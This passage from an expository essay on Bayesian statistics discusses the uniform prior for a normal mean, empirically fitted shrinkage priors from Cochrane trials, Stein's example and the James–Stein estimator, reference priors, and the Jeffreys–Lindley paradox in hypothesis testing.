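At one standard error, the odds on the sign are therefore about 3 to 1, not the 5 to 1 that the uniform prior gives. Van Zwet and Goodman (2022), in *How large should the next study be?*, found much the same in a larger set of 45,955 studies. At z = 1.04, the probability that the sign is correct was 0.78, instead of 0.85 under the uniform prior. In the weighing example, z = 1.5. If the object's excess weight came from a population like the Cochrane effects, the probability that it is positive would be 0.86, almost exactly what the prior N(0, 4) gave.

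The shrinkage decreases as z grows, because a large z is evidence for the widest component. A single normal prior for θ/s would shrink every estimate by the same fraction, even one of 6 standard errors.

Over all the trials, the usual 95% interval still covers the true effect about 95% of the time, as it must when coverage is 95% for every θ. But in the 2023 analysis, coverage is 97% among trials with a P-value above 0.05 and 89% among the rest. When the P-value is between 0.01 and 0.05, half of the estimates are too large by at least 56%. A reader who sees mainly significant results therefore sees intervals that cover the true effect less than 95% of the time and estimates that tend to be too large.

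### How far to trust the fitted distribution

A mixture of normal distributions centred on zero always has its highest density at zero, so the method assumes that smaller signal-to-noise ratios are more common than larger ones. The Z-Curve Development Team, in *A Comparison of the New Look and the Old Look at Z-Values* (2024), calls the method's assumptions unrealistic and reports that its own method does better on collections containing studies with higher power than Cochrane's. This is a good reason to check the mixture before using it in another field, but a weaker objection to using it for the Cochrane trials, because it fits their z-values closely.

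If trials with small z-values tend to go unpublished, the published trials make true effects look larger than they are, and estimates should be shrunk more than the table shows. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) reanalyses the Cochrane trials with a correction for selective reporting. The correction makes the intervals much wider, partly because it discards much of the sample, and the results are consistent with some, but limited, publication bias.

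The choice of collection matters more. Van Zwet and Gelman also fitted 86 replication studies from psychology and 178 placebo-controlled phase 3 trials, the large late-stage trials of a new drug. Under the psychology prior, an estimate of 1.96 standard errors shrinks by a factor of 1.7 and has a 9% probability of having the wrong sign. Under the phase 3 prior, it shrinks by a factor of 1.15 and the probability is 3%, close to the uniform prior's 2.5%. So the uniform prior is nearly right for well-funded trials of promising drugs but badly wrong for typical psychology experiments.

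*Meta-analysis with a single study* (van Zwet, Więcek and Gelman, 2024) puts a prior on the effect itself instead of on θ/s, using 18,368 Cochrane trials in 1,635 groups, where the trials in each group tested the same treatment. For a trial with an estimated effect of 0.7 standard deviations of the outcome and a standard error also of 0.7, this prior shrinks the estimate to 0.24 and gives probability 0.72 that the effect in that trial is positive. The probability that the treatment's average effect is positive is lower, at 0.67, because the effect varies between trials.

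In a simulated copy of the database, this prior reduced the mean squared error for the effect in the trial from 0.14 to 0.08. The simulation favours the method because it draws the effects from the fitted distribution, so they also checked the method on the real data by comparing each trial's estimate with the other trials of the same treatment. The improvement is an average over trials, but the unshrunk estimate is better when the true effect is large.

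### Does a prior from past trials answer a different question?

A defender of the uniform prior can accept all these figures. The uniform prior is supposed to show what can be inferred from one experiment alone, whereas a prior estimated from past trials shows what to believe about a trial picked at random from a collection. Someone interested in a particular drug may not care about the collection.

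Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn expected that both Bayesians and frequentists might refuse to treat a new trial as interchangeable with tens of thousands of others. A Bayesian might refuse because they know much more about the drug than that it is in a trial, and a frequentist because they imagine endless repetitions of this trial, not a draw from a mixed population. In *A Blizzard of Power Puzzles Replicate in Meta-Research* (Error Statistics, 2026), the philosopher Deborah Mayo makes a related complaint in passing, mocking unnamed researchers who generate a "superpopulation" of treatments, regard the one at hand as a random sample from it, and conclude that P-values exaggerate effects.

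Gelman's blog, Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, contains a strong reply and a mild one. The title of *Bayesians moving from defense to offense* (2023) quotes the opinion that it is "kind of irresponsible now" not to use the information from thousands of earlier trials. In *Understanding p-values* (2024), Gelman writes that a P-value has two valid interpretations, one that assumes a true effect of zero and one that averages over an estimated population of effects.

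The defence works for someone who reports x̄ and s and lets readers combine them with whatever they know, but it doesn't justify the posterior probability of 0.84. That number is supposed to be the probability that θ is positive given everything the analyst takes into account, and people act on it as such. The uniform prior gives 0.84 by assuming an imaginary population in which effects of a few standard errors are negligibly rare, not by leaving the population of effects out. If the analyst knows only that this is a medical trial, the Cochrane population is a much better guess.

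The way researchers choose sample sizes also gives a reason to doubt the uniform prior. Van Zwet and Goodman point out that a trial planned for 80% power has enough patients to make the hoped-for effect 2.8 standard errors. A larger trial would cost more and expose more patients than necessary, so researchers don't run trials precise enough to measure the hoped-for effect to a thousandth of its size. The standard error is therefore informative about θ.

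The symmetry argument also fits treatment effects poorly. In the weighing problem, the choice of standard weight was arbitrary, so shifting the origin changed nothing that mattered. A treatment effect has a natural origin at zero, and many treatments do little. Van Zwet and Gelman require only that conclusions stay consistent under a change of units and an exchange of the two treatments. They prove that this holds exactly when θ/s has a distribution that is symmetric about zero and doesn't depend on s. The Cochrane mixture and many other priors meet that condition.

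Priors for θ/s also have a serious fault. As van Zwet and Gelman acknowledge, these priors depend on the sample size, so they violate Bayes's theorem when more data arrive. Suppose θ/s has the prior N(0, 1), and a study of 100 people gives the estimate b. The posterior mean is b/2. If 300 more people also average b, updating that posterior gives 0.8b, but analysing all 400 at once with the prior rescaled to the new standard error gives 0.5b. The uniform prior gives b in both cases.

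### A hundred means at once

The uniform prior's exaggeration of size is fairly small compared with the uncertainty when there is one mean, but it can be very large when there are many. Suppose the laboratory weighs 100 different objects and expresses each result in units of its standard error, so that the readings xᵢ are independent and normal with means θᵢ and variance 1. Let |x|² be the sum of the squared readings and |θ|² the sum of the squared means, and suppose |x|² = 150.

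With a uniform prior on all the means, the posterior for each θᵢ is N(xᵢ, 1). The posterior mean of θᵢ² is xᵢ² + 1, since the average square of a variable is its squared mean plus its variance. Adding up the 100 objects gives

E(|θ|² | x) = |x|² + 100 = 250.

For fixed θ, the same rule shows that xᵢ² averages θᵢ² + 1, so |x|² averages |θ|² + 100. The unbiased estimate of |θ|² is therefore 150 − 100 = 50.

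Under the uniform prior, the posterior standard deviation of |θ|² is about 28, so 50 is about seven standard deviations below the estimate of 250. If |θ|² were 250, the squared length of the data would be about 350, give or take 35, and the observed value of 150 would be practically impossible. If |θ|² were 50, the squared length would be about 150, give or take 20, so the data clearly favour 50.

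For a single mean, the posterior mean of θ² exceeds the unbiased estimate by 2. With m means the excess is 2m, while the random variation grows only like √m. Berger and colleagues show that, as m increases, the uniform prior's posterior for the average squared mean, |θ|²/m, concentrates around the true value plus 2. A vague proper prior does not fix this. With a N(0, 1000) prior on each mean, the posterior mean of |θ|² is 249.6.

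The uniform prior favors long mean vectors more strongly as the number of means grows, because doubling the radius of a ball in m dimensions multiplies its volume by 2ᵐ. For a single mean, the prior gives values within R of zero half the weight it gives values within 2R, which is a mild preference for large values. For 100 means, the preference is very strong, since vectors of length below R get only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the weight given to those of length below 2R.

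Charles Stein published this example in 1959 against Fisher's fiducial argument, which gives the same distribution for θ as the uniform prior. When |x|² = 150, the posterior probability that |θ|² is greater than |x|² is above 0.999. But if |θ|² is 50, it is almost never greater than |x|² in repeated samples. The same prior still gives exact coverage for each mean separately and for their average, and coverage fails only for curved functions of the means, such as the length.

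### Beating the usual estimate

Stein had already found, in 1956, that the readings themselves are not the best estimates of three or more means. In 1961 he and Willard James gave an explicit improvement,

d(x) = (1 − (m − 2)/|x|²) · x,

which multiplies every reading by the same factor. In the example, the factor is 1 − 98/150, or 0.35. They judged an estimate by its total squared error, |d − θ|², averaged over samples. For the readings this average is m, whatever θ is.

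The proof uses integration by parts. For a normal variable with variance 1 and a suitably smooth function g, the average of (xᵢ − θᵢ)g(x) equals the average of the derivative of g with respect to xᵢ. Expanding the squared error of d gives

|x − θ|² − 2(m − 2) · Σ(xᵢ − θᵢ)xᵢ/|x|² + (m − 2)²/|x|².

Apply the rule to g = xᵢ/|x|². Its derivatives sum to (m − 2)/|x|², so the middle term averages −2(m − 2)² · E(1/|x|²), and the total is

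m − (m − 2)² · E(1/|x|²).

When m is 3 or more, the James–Stein estimator's average total squared error is below m for every θ. With 100 means, it is 2 if all the means are zero, about 35 if |θ|² is 50, and about 99 if |θ|² is 10,000. Using the readings themselves as the estimates gives 100 in every case.

No such improvement exists for a single mean. Suppose some estimate had an average squared error of at most 1 for every θ, and less for some θ. Its error varies continuously with θ, so it would be below 1 by at least some ε > 0 throughout a short interval. Under the prior N(0, τ²), that interval has probability of order 1/τ when τ is large, so the error averaged over the prior would be below 1 by an amount of at least order 1/τ. But the smallest average error that any estimate can achieve under this prior is τ²/(1 + τ²), which is below 1 by only 1/(1 + τ²). For large τ this difference is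 too small, which is a contradiction.

With m means, the required saving is of order 1/τᵐ and the possible saving is m/(1 + τ²). For two means, both are of order 1/τ², and Stein needed a finer argument to show that no estimator improves on the readings everywhere. For three or more, the required saving is smaller than the possible saving when τ is large, so the contradiction disappears.

The improvement is in the total error, and an individual estimate can become much worse. If one object has θ = 10 and the other 99 have θ = 0, the factor is about 0.5. The total error falls from 100 to about 51, but the estimate for the unusual object is about 5, so its squared error is about 25 instead of 1.

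The method also shrinks toward a point that the analyst chooses, such as zero. Any choice guarantees an improvement, and the gain is largest when the true means are near the chosen point. A shift-invariant estimate, which moves with the origin, can only add a fixed amount to each reading, and the best amount to add is zero. The readings are therefore the best shift-invariant estimates in any number of dimensions, but with three or more means, every shift-invariant estimate can be improved on.

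The same logic applies to shrinking estimates from medical trials. Under the 2023 Cochrane mixture, the average z² is 5.4, so the average squared signal-to-noise ratio is 4.4. A uniform prior for every trial would put it at 6.4. We can't detect this overestimate from a single trial, and the argument for one mean implies that no shrinkage method improves on the usual estimate for every possible effect. With data from thousands of trials, we can estimate roughly how large effects are and therefore how much to shrink.

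### A different prior for the length

Objective Bayesians responded to Stein's example by letting the prior depend on the quantity of interest. Bernardo, citing Stein, requires that the posteriors obtained in repeated sampling concentrate around the true value. The uniform prior does not meet this requirement for the length of θ, so a reference analysis of the length needs another prior.

The construction has two steps. Describe θ by its length r and its direction. Given r, every direction is equivalent by symmetry, so the prior for direction is uniform over the sphere. Averaging over directions leaves a model in which the data depend only on r. After k repetitions, the length of the average data vector is approximately normal with mean r and variance 1/k, the same for every r, so the reference prior for r is uniform. In terms of the individual means, the density is

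π(θ) ∝ |θ|^(−(m − 1)).

Dividing the uniform prior by |θ|^(m − 1) cancels the growth of volume with distance. For the 100 objects with |x|² = 150, the resulting prior gives |θ|² a posterior mean of 49.5 and a standard deviation of about 20. The posterior mean of each θᵢ is 0.32xᵢ, close to James and Stein's estimate of 0.35xᵢ.

If the question is the weight of the first object alone, the reference prior is still uniform, and the posterior is N(x₁, 1). If x₁ = 3, the laboratory reports 3 when somebody asks about the first object, but the posterior it uses for the length estimates that object's weight as about 0.97. Using the uniform prior for all 100 objects gives |θ|² a posterior mean of 250, because that mean is the sum of the posterior means of the squared weights. The posterior for the length gives 49.5. No single probability distribution for θ gives both answers, so a person can't believe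 both at once. This is harder to accept than the special prior for θ/σ, because here every variance is known and the uniform prior satisfies every invariance that singled it out for one mean.

For Bernardo this is no contradiction, because he never offered reference posteriors as beliefs. But if a decision depends on all the means together, the laboratory needs one joint distribution. Berger and colleagues look for overall priors for this purpose. They find that in many dimensions Jeffreys's rule is either "too diffuse", as it is here, or "too concentrated". One example of the second fault has 1,000 categories and only three observations, two in one category and one in another. Jeffreys's prior adds half an observation to every category, so the two categories that contain all the data receive a combined posterior probability of only 0.008.

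One of their methods is to choose a family of proper priors with an unknown parameter and apply the reference construction to that parameter. A simple version for the 100 objects gives each θᵢ the prior N(0, τ²) and estimates τ² from the data. Since xᵢ then has variance 1 + τ², and the squared readings average 1.5, the estimate is τ² = 0.5. Each θᵢ has the posterior N(xᵢ/3, 1/3), and the posterior mean of |θ|² is 100/3 + 150/9 = 50. The same joint posterior gives a sensible answer for the length and shrinks the individual estimates about as much as the James–Stein estimator does. However, it relies on two assumptions that don't come from the normal model: that the objects resemble one another and that zero is a natural centre.

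With m = 1, the density |θ|^(−(m − 1)) is constant, so the prior for the size of a single mean is again uniform and the conflict disappears. The claim that the normal mean has one objective prior therefore holds for a mean considered alone. But a laboratory that weighs 100 objects can treat them as 100 problems with one mean each or as one problem with 100 means. Since the readings are independent, the data don't determine which description is right, and the two can lead to different priors.

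## Why does the uniform prior fail when testing whether the mean is exactly zero?

The results so far concern estimating θ. A test is used to decide whether θ equals a specific value, such as θ = 0 when the object weighs exactly as much as the standard. A single point has no length, so under the uniform prior the posterior probability that θ = 0 is zero whatever the readings are. The same is true for N(0, 4) and any other prior with a density.

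Jeffreys's remedy was to give the exact value a probability of its own. Suppose that θ is 0 with probability ½ and otherwise follows a density g(θ). The Bayes factor for zero is the density of the sample mean if θ = 0, divided by its average density under g:

B = p(x̄ | θ = 0) / ∫ p(x̄ | θ)g(θ)dθ.

The posterior odds on zero are the prior odds multiplied by B, so the data favour zero if B is above 1 and count against it if B is below 1.

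If g has the constant density c, the integral equals c, and

B = exp(−z²/2) / (c · s√(2π)), where z = x̄/s.

In estimation c cancels, but here it appears only in the denominator, so the result depends on a constant that nothing in the model determines. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017) works out the case c = 1 with s = 1, where the posterior probability of zero is at most 0.285, reached when the reading is exactly 0. But c = 1 means a weight of 1 per unit of measurement, so the maximum changes with the unit. With c still equal to 1, it is 0.80 in a unit ten times larger and 0.04 in a unit ten times smaller.

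### Why a very wide prior does not help

In estimation, a wide normal prior gives practically the same answer as the uniform one, so it might seem a safe substitute here. If θ = 0, the sample mean is N(0, s²). If θ follows N(0, τ²), the sample mean is the sum of θ and an independent error, so it is N(0, τ² + s²). Dividing the first density by the second gives

B = √(1 + τ²/s²) · exp(−½ z² τ²/(τ² + s²)).

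If the 25 weighings average 5 mg instead of 3, with s = 2, then z = 2.5 and the two-sided p-value for θ = 0 is 0.012.

| τ (mg) | τ/s | Posterior of θ if it is not zero | Bayes factor for zero | Posterior probability of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | N(2.50, 2.00) | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 10 | N(4.95, 3.96) | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 100 | N(5.00, 4.00) | 4.4 | 0.81 |
| 2000 | 1000 | N(5.00, 4.00) | 44 | 0.98 |

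The data and the p-value are the same in every row, but the conclusion reverses. The last two priors give the same estimate of θ, but their Bayes factors differ by a factor of ten.

By Bayes's theorem, the posterior density at θ = 0 under the alternative is g(0)p(x̄ | θ = 0) divided by the integral in B, so B equals the posterior density at zero divided by the prior density at zero. In the last two rows, the posterior density is 0.0088 per milligram, while the prior density is 0.0020 in one and 0.00020 in the other. As τ grows, the posterior density levels off but the prior density keeps falling towards zero, so B grows without limit. In estimation, we can rescale the prior to stop it from vanishing, but we can't do this in a test because the comparison with zero is meaningful only if the prior has a total probability of 1.

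Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox*, finds exactly where the verdict changes. With k = τ²/s², B equals 1 when

(1 + k) log(1 + k) = z²k,

which has one positive solution if |z| > 1. For z = 2.5 it is k ≈ 511, or a prior standard deviation of 45 mg. The Bayes factor is lowest at k = z² − 1, where it is 0.18, so no normal prior centred on zero makes these data count against zero by more than about 5.5 to 1. If |z| is 1 or less, every such prior favours zero.

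Lovric calls the reversal a conflict within Bayesian inference, because two Bayesians can draw opposite conclusions about the same hypothesis from the same data. But they are comparing zero with different alternatives, a difference of a few milligrams in one case and hundreds of milligrams in the other. The data can favour zero over one and not the other without contradiction. Lovric is right, though, that the Bayes factor depends on the alternative as well as the data, so calling it objective is misleading unless something fixes the alternative.

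### What is informative about a wide prior

The prior N(0, 200²) gives probability 0.96 to a difference of more than 10 mg in either direction, even though it may look vague. An average of 5 mg therefore has a density of only 0.0020 per milligram under this prior, compared with 0.0088 if θ = 0. The average fits zero better than it fits the alternative, although it is 2.5 standard errors from zero.

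Widening the prior makes the alternative's prediction worse without limit, so B goes to infinity whatever the readings are. Maurice Bartlett pointed this out in 1957 and called infinite support for zero a "silly answer". *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021) shows that Jeffreys had already seen the problem in 1935, when he wrote that without information about the range of possible values, no number of observations could ever establish a difference.

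Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, finds nothing paradoxical in this. As the prior widens, the weight it gives to any region compatible with the data goes to zero, and someone completely undecided about the alternative has no reason to choose it over a definite value. He had earlier tried to rescue vague priors by also changing the prior probability ρ that the mean is zero, so that ρ = (1 − ρ)g(0). This cancels τ for wide priors, but gives the same posterior odds as the uniform density c = 1. The equation sets a ratio of probabilities equal to a density per milligram, so the answer again depends on the unit. Robert now has a different objection to the construction, which is that changing a density at a single point doesn't change the distribution it describes.

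### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

Bartlett was commenting on a paper by Lindley about a related problem, in which the prior stays fixed and the number of readings grows. Suppose τ = 10 mg and the average is always 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the p-value is always 0.05. With 25 readings, the average is 3.92 mg and B is 0.80. With 16,818 readings, a number Robert gives for this case, the average is 0.15 mg and B is 19. The posterior probability that the mean is zero is then 95%, even though the 95% confidence interval just excludes zero. In *A Statistical Paradox* (1957), Lindley concluded that a 5% significance level does not mean the same thing in a small sample as in a large one.

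When s is much smaller than τ, B is approximately (τ/s)exp(−z²/2), so at a fixed z it grows like √n. Jeffreys explained that if θ could have been anywhere within tens of milligrams, finding it within 0.15 mg of zero is a remarkable coincidence. If θ is zero, the only coincidence is that the average landed 1.96 standard errors away. He argued that one should accept the hypothesis that needs the less remarkable coincidence.

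Wagenmakers and Ly trace the paradox through the articles and books Jeffreys published from 1935 on, rejecting the common view that he mentioned it only in passing. One of his examples was an unexplained motion in the orbit of Venus that, if real, would have contradicted Einstein's law of gravitation. The estimated motion was 3.5 times its standard error, with a p-value of 0.0004, but it was based on 12,319 observations, and Jeffreys's Bayes factor was about 6 in favour of no effect.

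For a fixed z, B depends only on τ/s, so taking more readings and widening the prior have the same effect on B. The two should still be interpreted differently, because more readings bring the average closer to zero, which is evidence for zero, while widening the prior adds no evidence.

Robert also points out that z does not stay fixed as readings accumulate. If θ is zero, z follows a standard normal distribution at every sample size. Otherwise, z grows like √n, and eventually both the p-value and the Bayes factor are evidence against zero. The conflict persists only if the true mean is within a few standard errors of zero. Bernardo objects that in that case the Bayes factor accepts a false hypothesis. If θ is really 0.15 mg, the laboratory with 16,818 readings wrongly accepts zero, although the error is only 0.15 mg.

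*Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) concludes that the Bayesian method, though useful under some conditions, breaks down in this problem. Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, blames the use of an exact value to stand for a small range of acceptable ones. But using a small range does not remove the conflict. If N(0, 0.1²) replaces the exact zero, so that differences of about 0.1 mg count as no difference, the Bayes factor for the 16,818 readings rises from 19 to 39. This is because the observed average of 0.15 mg is more probable under the revised hypothesis than under exact zero. With still more readings at the same z, the factor approaches 100, the ratio of the two prior widths. Wagenmakers and Ly note more generally that the conflict requires only that the sceptic's prior be more concentrated around zero than the proponent's.

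They also show that it can arise for a single Bayesian. In each of three invented data sets, with 20, 82 and 332 observations, the odds that the effect is positive rather than negative, if it exists, are 48 to 1. The Bayes factors for the existence of the effect are 2, 1 and ½, respectively, so a person can be nearly sure of the sign of an effect, if there is one, and still doubt that there is one.

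### Priors designed for testing

In 1948, Jeffreys concluded that estimation and testing need different priors. He argued that the mere suggestion that a parameter is zero creates some presumption that it is fairly small. His testing prior for a normal mean is the Cauchy density

g(θ) = 1/(πσ(1 + θ²/σ²)),

a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails than the normal. He chose the width σ, the standard deviation of one reading, because nothing else in the problem could set the scale.

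Jeffreys's reasons for choosing the Cauchy shape come from the case in which σ is also unknown. Robert and colleagues report two requirements. First, a single reading should leave B at 1, because it reveals nothing about the scatter. Any prior symmetric about zero meets this requirement. Second, if several readings agree exactly on a value other than zero, B should be 0, because the measurements appear to have no error. The prior N(0, σ²) fails the second requirement. With the standard prior 1/σ for the scatter, n identical readings give B = (1 + n)^(−(n−1)/2), so five readings of exactly 7 mg would count against zero by only 36 to 1. The Cauchy prior's tails are heavy enough to make B zero.

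When σ is known, neither reason applies, because a single reading is informative and the Bayes factor B already goes to zero as z grows under a normal prior. Only Jeffreys's argument for the width remains, and it leads to several priors.

The unit-information prior is N(0, σ²), which contains as much information as one reading. In another method, developed by Berger and Luis Pericchi, the analyst combines the uniform prior with one reading xᵢ to get the proper posterior N(xᵢ, σ²), then uses that as the prior for the other readings. The constant c cancels. So that the result doesn't depend on which reading is chosen, the analyst averages 1/B over all choices of xᵢ. For large n, this is equivalent to using the prior N(0, 2σ²), which Berger and Pericchi call an intrinsic prior.

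| Testing prior (σ = 10, s = 2) | B if x̄ = 3.92 (p = 0.05) | B if x̄ = 5 (p = 0.012) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-information, N(0, 100) | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Intrinsic, N(0, 200) | 1.09 | 0.33 |
| Jeffreys's Cauchy, width 10 | 1.08 | 0.35 |

The rules give roughly similar results, but they don't always favour the same hypothesis. The result also depends on details within each rule. In the training method, averaging the logarithms of the Bayes factors instead of 1/B changes the result from 0.33 to about 0.40. Lovric gives a similar example from the statistics program JASP, whose default for tests of a mean is a Cauchy prior of width 0.707σ. With z = 2 and 50 observations, this width gives a Bayes factor of almost exactly 1, while a width of 0.6σ gives 0.9 and a width of σ gives 1.3.

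A larger difficulty is deciding what counts as one reading. Suppose the balance takes 100 electronic samples for each number it displays. Counting the samples instead of the displayed numbers makes n = 2,500 and σ = 100, but x̄ is still 5 and s is still 2. The unit-information prior becomes N(0, 100²), and B rises from 0.25 to 2.2, so the data now favour zero. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, raises this problem for particle physics, where the standard error combines many calibrations and there is often no natural n.

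A prior that depends on s instead of σ would avoid the question. Bartlett suggested shrinking τ like 1/√n, arguing that researchers collect large samples when they expect small effects. Wagenmakers and Ly object that the data could then never convincingly support a mean of zero. If τ always equals s, for example, B is at most √2, however many readings the laboratory takes and however close their average is to zero. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) looks for a prior that makes the comparison independent of sample size without shrinking τ, and arrives at another improper prior.

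Symmetry cannot determine the prior, because testing whether the mean is zero makes zero a special point. Shifting the origin changes the problem, as it does for treatment effects, so the only remaining symmetries are reflection and changes of units. All the priors in the table respect both, and so do infinitely many others. Cousins quotes a 1987 statement by Berger and Mohan Delampady that there is "clearly no objective Bayesian analysis" of a precise hypothesis. Berger has since helped develop several default priors for testing, and Cousins considers the search still open. Consonni, Fouskakis and colleagues (2018), in *Prior Distributions for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, also separate priors for estimation from priors for comparing models.

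### Is exact zero the right question?

Many statisticians reply that the problem lies in the hypothesis, because two objects never weigh exactly the same and a drug rarely has exactly no effect. Cousins quotes Joseph Kadane, who spent about 15 years looking for a null hypothesis he could seriously believe and found only one, in a test of an astrologer.

Some exact values are serious candidates, however. In Lindley's genetics example, two genes on different chromosomes are inherited independently, so their linkage parameter is exactly ½. If there are n chromosomes of similar length, this value has a prior probability of about (n − 1)/n. Cousins describes a search for a particle decay that accepted theory put at a rate of 10⁻¹⁷ or less. Earlier work had excluded rates above 10⁻⁸, and the new experiment aimed at a precision of 10⁻¹². With a normal prior of width 10⁻⁸, cut off at zero because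 a rate can't be negative, a result four standard errors above zero would still give a Bayes factor of 1.7 in favour of no decay. Physicists in this position do believe the null hypothesis, and they do not know how wide the prior under the alternative should be.

If the mean is unlikely to be exactly zero, the uniform prior can still be used to test whether it is close to zero. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) notes that one can test an interval around zero with a single prior, even an improper one. With x̄ = 5 and s = 2, the posterior probability that θ is within 1 mg of zero is 0.021. The prior's arbitrary constant cancels because the same density covers the interval and the rest of the line. The paradox returns only if the analyst gives the interval extra prior probability, as in the calculation with N(0, 0.1²).

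The uniform prior works in one-sided tests for the same reason. In a test of θ ≤ 0 against θ > 0, both halves of the line have the same density c, which cancels. When x̄ = 5, the posterior probability of θ ≤ 0 is 0.006, again equal to the one-sided p-value. Cousins credits a 1987 paper by George Casella and Roger Berger with showing that the conflict between p-values and Bayesian answers largely disappears in such tests. Jeffreys agreed that the tail area gives the probability that an estimate has the wrong sign, provided that a true value of zero is not under consideration.

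Bernardo keeps the uniform prior even for an exact value, by changing what a test is. He asks how much the laboratory should expect to lose if it acts as though θ were zero. His loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model with the true θ and the model with θ = 0, which for n readings is θ²/(2s²). Under the posterior N(x̄, s²), the average of θ² is x̄² + s², so the expected loss is

d = (1 + z²)/2.

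For z = 2.5, d is 3.6, and the laboratory rejects zero if d is above a chosen limit. The constant c cancels, and no value of θ gets a special probability. But a limit on d is just a limit on |z|. For example, d exceeds 5 when |z| exceeds 3. As Cousins notes, such a test never becomes certain to accept a true hypothesis. If θ is zero, a test with a limit of 5 rejects it 0.27% of the time, however many readings there are.

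The loss also measures how easy a difference is to detect from the readings, not how much it matters. With z = 1.96, d is 2.4 both for 25 readings averaging 3.92 mg and for 16,818 readings averaging 0.15 mg. If the laboratory cared about the squared error in its weights, its expected loss from treating θ as zero would be 19.4 mg² in the first case and 0.03 mg² in the second. The uniform prior can be used to calculate the expected value of either loss, but the laboratory has to decide which loss it cares about.
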